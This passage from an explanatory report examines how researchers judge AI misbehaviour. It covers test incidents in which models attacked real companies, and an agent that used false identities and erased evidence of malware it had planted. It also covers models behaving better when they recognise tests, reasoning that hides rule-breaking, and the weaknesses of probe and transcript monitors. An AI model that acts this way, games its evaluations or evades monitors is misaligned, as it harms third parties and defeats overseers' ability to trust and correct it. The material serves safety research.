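For an internal research model involved in another incident, the researchers compared two kinds of answer. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task, and no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right sort of check, but the evidence may be weak because there were only 15 other answers to the same question. Even if signs of rationalisation were equally common in both groups, a group that small would contain none about half the time.

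The internal evidence therefore added a little support to a conclusion that rested on other evidence. Anthropic's researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than their interpretability tools, because they had more experience interpreting that reasoning and those answers. Before anyone found the incidents, Anthropic had already written in the system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its occasional reckless actions were transgressive. The company still accepted a more innocent explanation in July.

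### What the logs show and what they leave out

A log records one course of events, which may not be typical. The internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched the internet for the target, decided after some tests that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an unrelated system. Eventually it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers ran it again from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original log is poor evidence that this model backs off once it realises that its target is real.

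They also changed the model's instructions so that it could end a task that had become impossible. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests a simple precaution for anyone who designs such tests, which is to let the model end impossible tasks. Discovering this didn't require any knowledge of the model's internals.

In the third incident, the log of Claude Opus 4.7 was franker. The model could not find the secret information on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and wrote that the company's site was real. It attacked anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. The researchers wanted to know whether it had ignored the risk to a real company or thought that it had permission, so they ran it again with different information about the site:

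| What the researchers added | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining access consisted of reading pages. The model's behaviour evidently depended more on permission than on whether the site was real. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it usually answered yes, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. These results explain its behaviour well enough to suggest what to put in the next prompt, and Anthropic reports no evidence from the model's internals for this case.

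In another incident, on 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was again Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

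The records showed in some detail what the agent did. The Record reports that it researched the project's developers, created several accounts, used some of them to endorse its own work, and emailed the developers under false names. When another user spotted the malware, the agent rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence.

AISI's researchers, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The agent covered its tracks, but it might have done the same if it thought the developers were characters in an exercise. AISI did not need to know this to stop its tests. A developer might need to know it when deciding how to retrain the model, because mistaking the real world for a test is a different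 problem from knowing the actions are real and continuing anyway.

### From cause to repair

Someone who knew what the models had done, but not why, could have recommended the two quickest fixes. One was to isolate the test environments from the internet as intended, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four of its incidents. The other was to add monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets online. Anthropic had introduced these monitors by the end of August.

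Knowing about the biased reasoning did expose a weakness in another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning would not be a complete solution, though. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

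Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning. It found milder examples in 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. These examples did not become more common as training went on, so rewards did not seem to be reinforcing the habit directly. The researchers identified no single cause, and nobody has explained how the model's parts produce such reasoning.

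Anthropic's researchers still found a way to reduce the bias. Some of the company's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. The researchers resumed training from a half-trained version of Mythos 5, using a wider range of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the retrained model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

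The reason this repair works is unknown, so an overseer would want to know how far to trust it. The score depends on what a model writes, so a model could improve its score by writing fairer reasoning while remaining just as willing to do harm. Counting harmful actions is a partial check. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the newer models did so only when they had written that the environment was fake. Because it was fake, the researchers could not tell how these models would behave on the real internet.

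The replies in Russian are the clearest case of reading a model's internals helping towards a repair. The reading pointed researchers to the faulty data, which a developer can correct or remove. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without that data, which would have tested both their explanation and the repair.

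## Checking whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use

Anthropic could not tell whether its newer models would be as reckless on the real internet as they were in a simulated hacking exercise, because they did severe harm only after writing that the exercise was fake. The same doubt affects any test that a model might recognise. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. The argument that it undermines testing runs as follows:

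1. Before release, an overseer learns how a model will behave in use mainly by testing it.
2. The model may recognise that it is in a test.
3. When it does, it may behave differently from how it would in use.
4. Its outputs need not reveal that it has recognised the test.
5. So a model may pass its tests and misbehave in use, and the results may give the overseer no warning.

More tests of the same kind may not solve this problem. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, an overseer can normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But suppose the model sometimes misbehaves in use and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises all 10,000 tests, neither they nor a million more like them would show her how often it fails in use. If it fails to recognise one test in ten, only about 1,000 of the tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use,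 and she can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. She therefore has to know how often the model recognises her tests to work out what they show about its failure rate.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an automated auditor put the model in invented situations, and in about 13 per cent of conversations the model refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK's AISI tried an early version in its own scenarios, and it mentioned unprompted that it was in a test 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

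These figures measure how often a model mentions a test, which may differ greatly from how often it recognises one. When AISI asked the models to classify scenarios as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the older models. The older models could apparently tell the difference too, but seldom mentioned it. This supports the fourth premise, although a model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question beforehand.

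The number of comments can also change for other reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30 per cent more comments than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and new wording in those refusals than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Some models have identified the exact test they were taking. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

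It is hard to stop models from becoming aware that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models, describes a short training run in which this awareness increased even though the researchers had first removed all the examples that showed it.

Newer models mention tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them significantly more than earlier models. It also reported that the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting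 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in use.

Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5.2 for awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings showed a link between awareness of a test and a concrete choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

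In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026), who quotes these figures, complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer needs to know this, because a model that recognises tests is harder to test only if recognising them changes its behaviour.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

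Before Sonnet 4.5's release, Apollo Research found that an early version did not deceive anyone in its tests, while comparable models did so up to 12 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But this version also clearly referred to being tested in 58 per cent of cases, and in at least some tests it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it had recognised the test. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the good result, but could not confirm it either, because a crude scenario might make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

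Anthropic's researchers therefore collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of a test, steered the model away from each one, and recorded what it did. Ten of the directions were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". To get the other four, the researchers gave the model pairs of contrasting texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In one pair, for example, one text announced a fictional scenario and the other announced a real one.

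One set of 100 scenarios consisted of honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that it has been sharing its company's trade secrets with students and can delete the evidence without leaving a record. The researchers also used scenarios about sabotaging research and committing financial crimes.

| Scenarios | Unmodified model mentioned a test | Unmodified model did harm | Model did harm under the most effective suppression |
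|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often, but only some of these suppressions led to harmful actions. The figure of 8 to 9 per cent is the highest of the 14 results, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible while keeping the model coherent. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the model did nothing harmful in about 1,000 responses when they suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. The result for research sabotage is much weaker, with between one and a few harmful actions in 50 responses.

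Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested probably accounts for only part of its good behaviour. Even with that awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and more than 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training also improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

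The scenario about trade secrets is evidence that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. The unmodified model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed one of the directions. Anthropic infers that unstated awareness may have contributed to the refusal. It also says that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering whether it should.

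The researchers checked whether the directions also mattered when nobody was steering the model. They took 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier version and measured how active four of the features were. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of these features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance.

### How a natural-language autoencoder learns

Suppressing a direction can show that it affects behaviour, but it is an indirect way to find out whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has also tried to read this from the model's activations with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that helped trace the replies in Russian to faulty training data. How much to trust these readings depends partly on how the NLA learns.

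An NLA's describer and rebuilder both start as copies of the model under study. The describer puts an activation into words, and the rebuilder tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. The description has fewer than 500 tokens, which limits how much information about the activation can reach the rebuilder.

Training tries to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. If *h* is an activation, *z* its description and *AR(z)* the rebuilder's attempt, the reconstruction loss *L* is the average of the squared distance between *h* and *AR(z)*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert this into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

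FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A rebuilder that output the mean activation whatever the text would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. The NLAs in the study had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The rebuilder learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. This doesn't work directly for the describer, because it produces separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. The describer instead learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that lead the rebuilder to make smaller errors.

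This process does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also tested whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code that only the rebuilder could read. They found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the FVE.

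The descriptions are still often wrong in their details. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. More training did not make false claims less common.

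The researchers could discover these patterns because they could check each claim against the passages. They have no way to check a claim that the model thinks it is in a test. An NLA may make the same kinds of mistake about a model's beliefs as about the text the model has read, but nobody has been able to test this.

### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it discovers that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

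Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. A grader model then labelled each description as referring to a test or not. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one of its descriptions referred to a test. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

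By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, it never mentioned a test. For comparison, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were about designing evaluations.

The gap between tests and real use is less clear than it looks from these numbers. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate of flags in such work could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5 per cent may be no different. The measure is also sensitive to small errors, because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the NLA and the grader together wrongly identified a test in one description in 1,000, they would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

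The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had stated openly, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of words right next to an open statement of awareness did not mention a test.

### What the checks leave unproved

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its belief and checked whether the NLA's readings changed too. One such check compared tests with real use.

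The second used steering. The researchers found a direction by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with those on a matching prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction increased the awareness measured by the NLA and subtracting it reduced that awareness, even where the model never mentioned a test.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

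These results show that the NLA responds to something connected with tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that it can identify a model's unstated awareness of being tested. But they use it only to compare conditions, because a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

Even this conclusion may be slightly too strong. Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness said only that a problem matched the format of a well-known benchmark. A model could represent this resemblance without concluding anything about its own situation. The resemblance would be stronger in tests than in real use and weaker after a rewrite, so two of the checks would give the same results whether or not the model was aware of being tested. The steering check is more direct, but it mainly shows that the NLA can read a direction the researchers have just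 added.

Another experiment connected an NLA's descriptions to behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the rebuilder, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs, which made it give odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model's choice depended on. But it was a toy case, and the original behaviour was so fragile that the researchers apparently could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

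### Methods that use only inputs and outputs

An overseer can directly measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is in a test. The blogger peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding a sentence to one honeypot task to say that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it.

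The post calls these results very tentative because they come from one task and a couple of days' work, but its other observations fit the same pattern. On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice thinks it generally lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, an overseer who used only honeypots would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than it is.

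Telling a model that it is being tested requires no access to its internals, but this method can miss the effect of test awareness on its behaviour. If the model has already recognised the test, telling it so will change nothing, even if its awareness is the only reason it is behaving well. The overseer would need to make the model less suspicious, but the model has little reason to believe a prompt saying that this is not a test. Suppressing a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested may reduce its suspicion where a prompt can't.

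Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but prefer an NLA because the question could prompt the model to combine clues it had not combined while responding, and because a deceptive model could lie. They suggest that an NLA is less prone to both problems because it reads one activation at a time and learns to describe what is there. These expectations are reasonable, but without a comparison of the two methods on the same transcripts, the NLA's readings remain open to the elicitation confounder.

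More realistic tests address the second premise. If nothing distinguishes a test from real use, a model cannot recognise the test, and nobody has to find out what the model believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company and gives them realistic infrastructure. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, reports making a set that was indistinguishable from records of real use. A more capable model might still find a clue that Ivanov's check missed, and there may be no real records of the most dangerous situations to imitate.

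Ivanov also suggests that it would be acceptable for models to suspect a test during real use, as long as they could not tell tests from real use. This would make tests informative, but it could be dangerous. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model kept calling the real internet a simulation while it attacked real systems.

Lastly, an overseer can compare test results with a model's behaviour in real use. When Anthropic's staff tried early versions of Sonnet 4.5 on their coding work, a monitor checked about 10 per cent of the model's actions. It found no more worrying behaviour than in earlier models, and Anthropic noticed no surprising differences between tests and use. This is some reassurance about ordinary work, but situations such as a chance to cover up a crime rarely arise in coding.

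All these methods become less reliable if the model is trying to defeat them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that if Mythos Preview had been misaligned at the end of its training, the assessment of its alignment would probably have been less reliable. So an overseer shouldn't treat the assessment as an independent check on whether training went well. Anthropic does not plan to rely on realistic tests alone, and intends to keep using other arguments for safety as well.

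### Finding a representation and understanding it

Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without understanding how that awareness worked. They found directions by subtracting some activations from others, or chose features by their labels and by when they were active, then steered the model away from them and observed the results. They wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanisms behind the effect. Finding a direction was enough to show that some of the model's good behaviour in tests might depend on recognising the tests, so Anthropic could conclude that they needed to be more realistic.

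Results are harder to interpret when suppression has no effect. The model committed no financial crimes under any of the interventions, which may mean that awareness of being tested played no part in its restraint, or that the researchers suppressed the wrong directions. Anthropic suggests that some directions may relate more to mentioning a test and others to recognising it. If so, a model could stop commenting on tests while still recognising them, and an overseer who watched only the comments would be wrongly reassured. To rule this out, she would need to know that she had found everything the model uses to recognise a test, which requires a good deal of mechanistic understanding.

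Understanding the model would also help to interpret the harm that suppression caused. A suppressed direction might represent something like ethical caution as well as suspicion. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the prompts and labels behind the directions do not refer to good or bad behaviour, but it cannot rule this out. A feature for fake or suspicious content might also be useful in real use, for example when someone tries to trick the model into a fraud. Suppressing that feature could make the model behave worse than it otherwise would in either tests or use. The rate of 8 to 9 per cent is therefore not a forecast of how often the model would misbehave in use.

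Anthropic points out that a model may behave better when it recognises a test without any scheming, because the test may simply remind it of its ethical principles. In that case, a developer might get the same good behaviour in use by putting a reminder in the model's instructions. If the model instead behaves well because it expects to be watched, a reminder would probably not help, and the developer would have reason to withhold it from release.

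Researchers might be able to settle which explanation is right by tracing how the model's representation of a test leads to a refusal. They might also settle it with a simpler experiment, in which they again suppress the model's awareness of being tested, add a reminder of its principles that doesn't hint at a test, and see whether the harmful actions stop.

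## Monitoring deployed models with internal signals

Once a model is released, an overseer can watch what it does with real inputs, but usually not all of it. If a bank's loan model handles 20,000 applications a day and the overseer's staff have time to read 50, a monitor has to choose which 50. Some monitors also stop a model before it acts. For either task, a monitor only has to separate the cases that need attention from the rest, and it could do this well even if nobody knew why it worked.

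A monitor can use the model's actions, the reasoning it writes before acting, or its activations. Written reasoning is the easiest of these to follow but can be misleading, as it was for the monitor that read the transcripts of Mythos 5's attack on real systems.

### How a linear probe becomes a monitor

Suppose the loan model occasionally invents a missed payment that does not appear in the applicant's file, and the overseer wants an alarm when this happens. She could build a linear probe as follows:

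1. Collect past decisions and have staff label each one according to whether it contains an invented payment.
2. Run the model on them again and save its activations from one layer at a fixed point, such as the last word of the decision.
3. Have a program find weights that give high scores to activations from decisions with an invented payment and low scores to the others.
4. Score some ordinary decisions that played no part in the earlier steps, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
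5. Score each new decision as the model makes it, and send it to a member of staff if the score is above the threshold.

If an activation consists of the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, its score is

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

where the *w*s are the weights and *b* moves every score up or down by the same amount.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a toy example with three neurons. A researcher gives a model various texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). With these numbers as weights and *b* at zero, a new text with activations (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.55, and one with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores about 0.12, so the first is more likely to be about cats. Subtracting the average for texts about other things from the cat average gives better weights, because it removes what all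 texts have in common.

The overseer can do all this without knowing what her probe responds to, but she may then fail to notice that it is detecting the wrong thing. If most of the invented payments in her examples concerned self-employed people, the probe may have learned to detect self-employment. She can guard against this by adding many accurate decisions about self-employed people to the examples. She also needs access to the activations while the model is running, so a bank that rents its model over the internet would have to ask the developer to run the probe.

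### Cost and false alarms

Probes take very little compute to run. In a model with 70 billion weights and activations about 8,000 numbers long, a probe uses roughly 16,000 arithmetic operations to score one token, while the model uses about 140 billion to process it. Labelling the examples used to train the probe will cost far more than running it.

A monitor that reads text is usually a second language model, which has to process everything the monitored model writes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use in which its model GPT-6 Astra operates tools, "with significant compute cost".

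False alarms are a problem for both kinds of monitor, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 interactions in every million are harmful. A probe catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A text monitor catches 90 per cent and also wrongly flags 1 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results per million interactions are:

| Arrangement | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
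|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads everything | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Text monitor reads everything | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Text monitor reads only what the probe flags | 86 | 100 | 46% |

In the last arrangement, the text monitor checks about one interaction in a hundred, so it costs about a hundredth as much to run, and staff have 186 cases to examine instead of 10,000. However, this arrangement misses a few more cases. Its advantage is also smaller if the same harmless interactions tend to set off both monitors, which might happen when a customer jokes about fraud.

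A real probe's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to detect and in what text. The probe for the model that wrote insecure code was almost perfect, while Taylor and colleagues' probes for hidden abilities gave false alarms. An accurate probe can also fail on slightly different inputs, as Huang and colleagues' did when lira signs replaced dollar signs. The threshold in step 4 is therefore reliable only to the extent that the test traffic resembles the real traffic.

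### What GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals

A probe is most useful where the text lacks the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a monitor that saw only the model's written reasoning, one that saw only its actions and outputs, and one that saw both. OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. But if a model does badly on a safety research task, its actions may not show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to.

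In these tests, Astra performed a task and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor. On some tasks, the researchers put a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. On others, it had to identify the steps Astra had taken or decide whether Astra had cheated on a programming problem. The score was roughly the share of real cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that caught 80 per cent and cleared 90 per cent would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

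Monitors that could see the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But the researchers found Astra's reasoning less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and the monitor that saw everything also did worse on Astra. This was mainly because Astra's reasoning was often short or even empty, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tasks the gap largely closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length.

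On programming problems that could be solved only by breaking a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the rule, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment. On a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

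The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But on one task, Astra scored better only because it hid confidential figures less well.

OpenAI also measured how well models could control their reasoning when told to, for example by writing it all in lowercase. The UK's AISI ran its own version of this test and also measured how hard a mathematics problem the models could solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed the difficulty as a length of time, for problems that a model gets right half the time.

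| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

These results measure ability, and a model that can write its reasoning in lowercase on request may never disguise it for its own purposes. AISI made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. It also warned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Still, a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't need to write down. AISI found that the reasoning Astra did write was compressed but mostly understandable. Outside users see only summaries of this reasoning, and in some long tests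 up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning improved. Training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning less informative, but the company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. It also says the cause was not the model's new architecture, which had already raised concern. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language because the model uses recurrent depth, a technique that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the first report of this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design.

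OpenAI released Astra because its tests suggested that the model respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but only 60 per cent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved two thirds as much, rather than half as much.

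The evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2 concerns its broader "covert capabilities", which presumably means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi writes that the model's covert capabilities are stronger than its predecessors', but that Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to overturn its argument. A model's covert capabilities could grow while its written reasoning remained as informative as before. The figures cheema quotes for awareness of being tested are a separate measurement, taken from the model's internals.

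OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, among other alternatives. These monitors would not depend on what the model writes, but a probe still needs labelled examples of the behaviour it has to detect, and there may be none for the most dangerous behaviour.

### Flagging an unusual mechanism

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a monitor that would not need such examples. It would learn how a model normally produces a certain kind of output and flag any output of that kind that the model produced in a different way. The monitor could represent the normal mechanism in a form that no person could understand.

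ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an AI that chooses actions by predicting what sensors will show afterwards. Suppose it looks for actions after which cameras will show smiling faces. It might find one that makes people happy, or one that tampers with the cameras so that they show a convincing fake. The predicted pictures could be identical, but the model would predict smiles in the first case because it predicts happy people, and in the second because it predicts a fake. A monitor that detected this difference could block the second action, even if nobody had given it an example of tampering.

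The same idea would also work for the loan model that approves any application mentioning a particular estate agent. Its approvals normally depend on income, debts and credit history. An approval that depended on the estate agent's name would be unusual, so the monitor would flag it even though nobody had thought to test the effect of estate agents' names.

The idea works only if a program can tell the two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time, and ARC does not know whether this is always possible. Its hardest example uses Fermat's test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime. The test takes a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. For *n* = 7 and *a* = 3, the power is 2,187 and the remainder is 3, so 7 passes. For *n* = 9 and *a* = 2, the power is 512 and the remainder is 8, so 9 fails.

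Every prime passes Fermat's test whatever *a* is, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (561 − 1). So a number can pass for two different reasons, and the result looks the same. In the analogy, a prime corresponds to people who are really happy, and a Carmichael number to cameras that someone has tampered with.

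Better tests can distinguish primes from composite numbers like 561 that pass Fermat's test. If *n* is prime, the only smaller positive numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test checks for numbers like 67 while doing much the same calculation as Fermat's. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found the better ones in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way for a program to turn Fermat's test into a better one. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts tampered cameras well, without giving anyone a way to recognise when it is doing so.

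The post's author knows of no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. The author doesn't find this very reassuring, because it is hard even to say exactly what makes two mechanisms different, and gives about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

This problem gives no reason to prefer understanding over signals. ARC points out that if no efficient method exists for recognising tampering, interpretability can't supply one, however well people understand the model in other respects. ARC also wants a guarantee that holds in the worst case, whereas a bank might be content with a monitor that recognised most unusual mechanisms. The bank's more immediate problem would be false alarms, since the first applicant who is paid in a foreign currency might cause the model to do something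 unusual but correct.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now favours work that is practical, as OpenAI's monitors are. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why, in 2025, Nanda and his colleagues stopped aiming for complete explanations of models.

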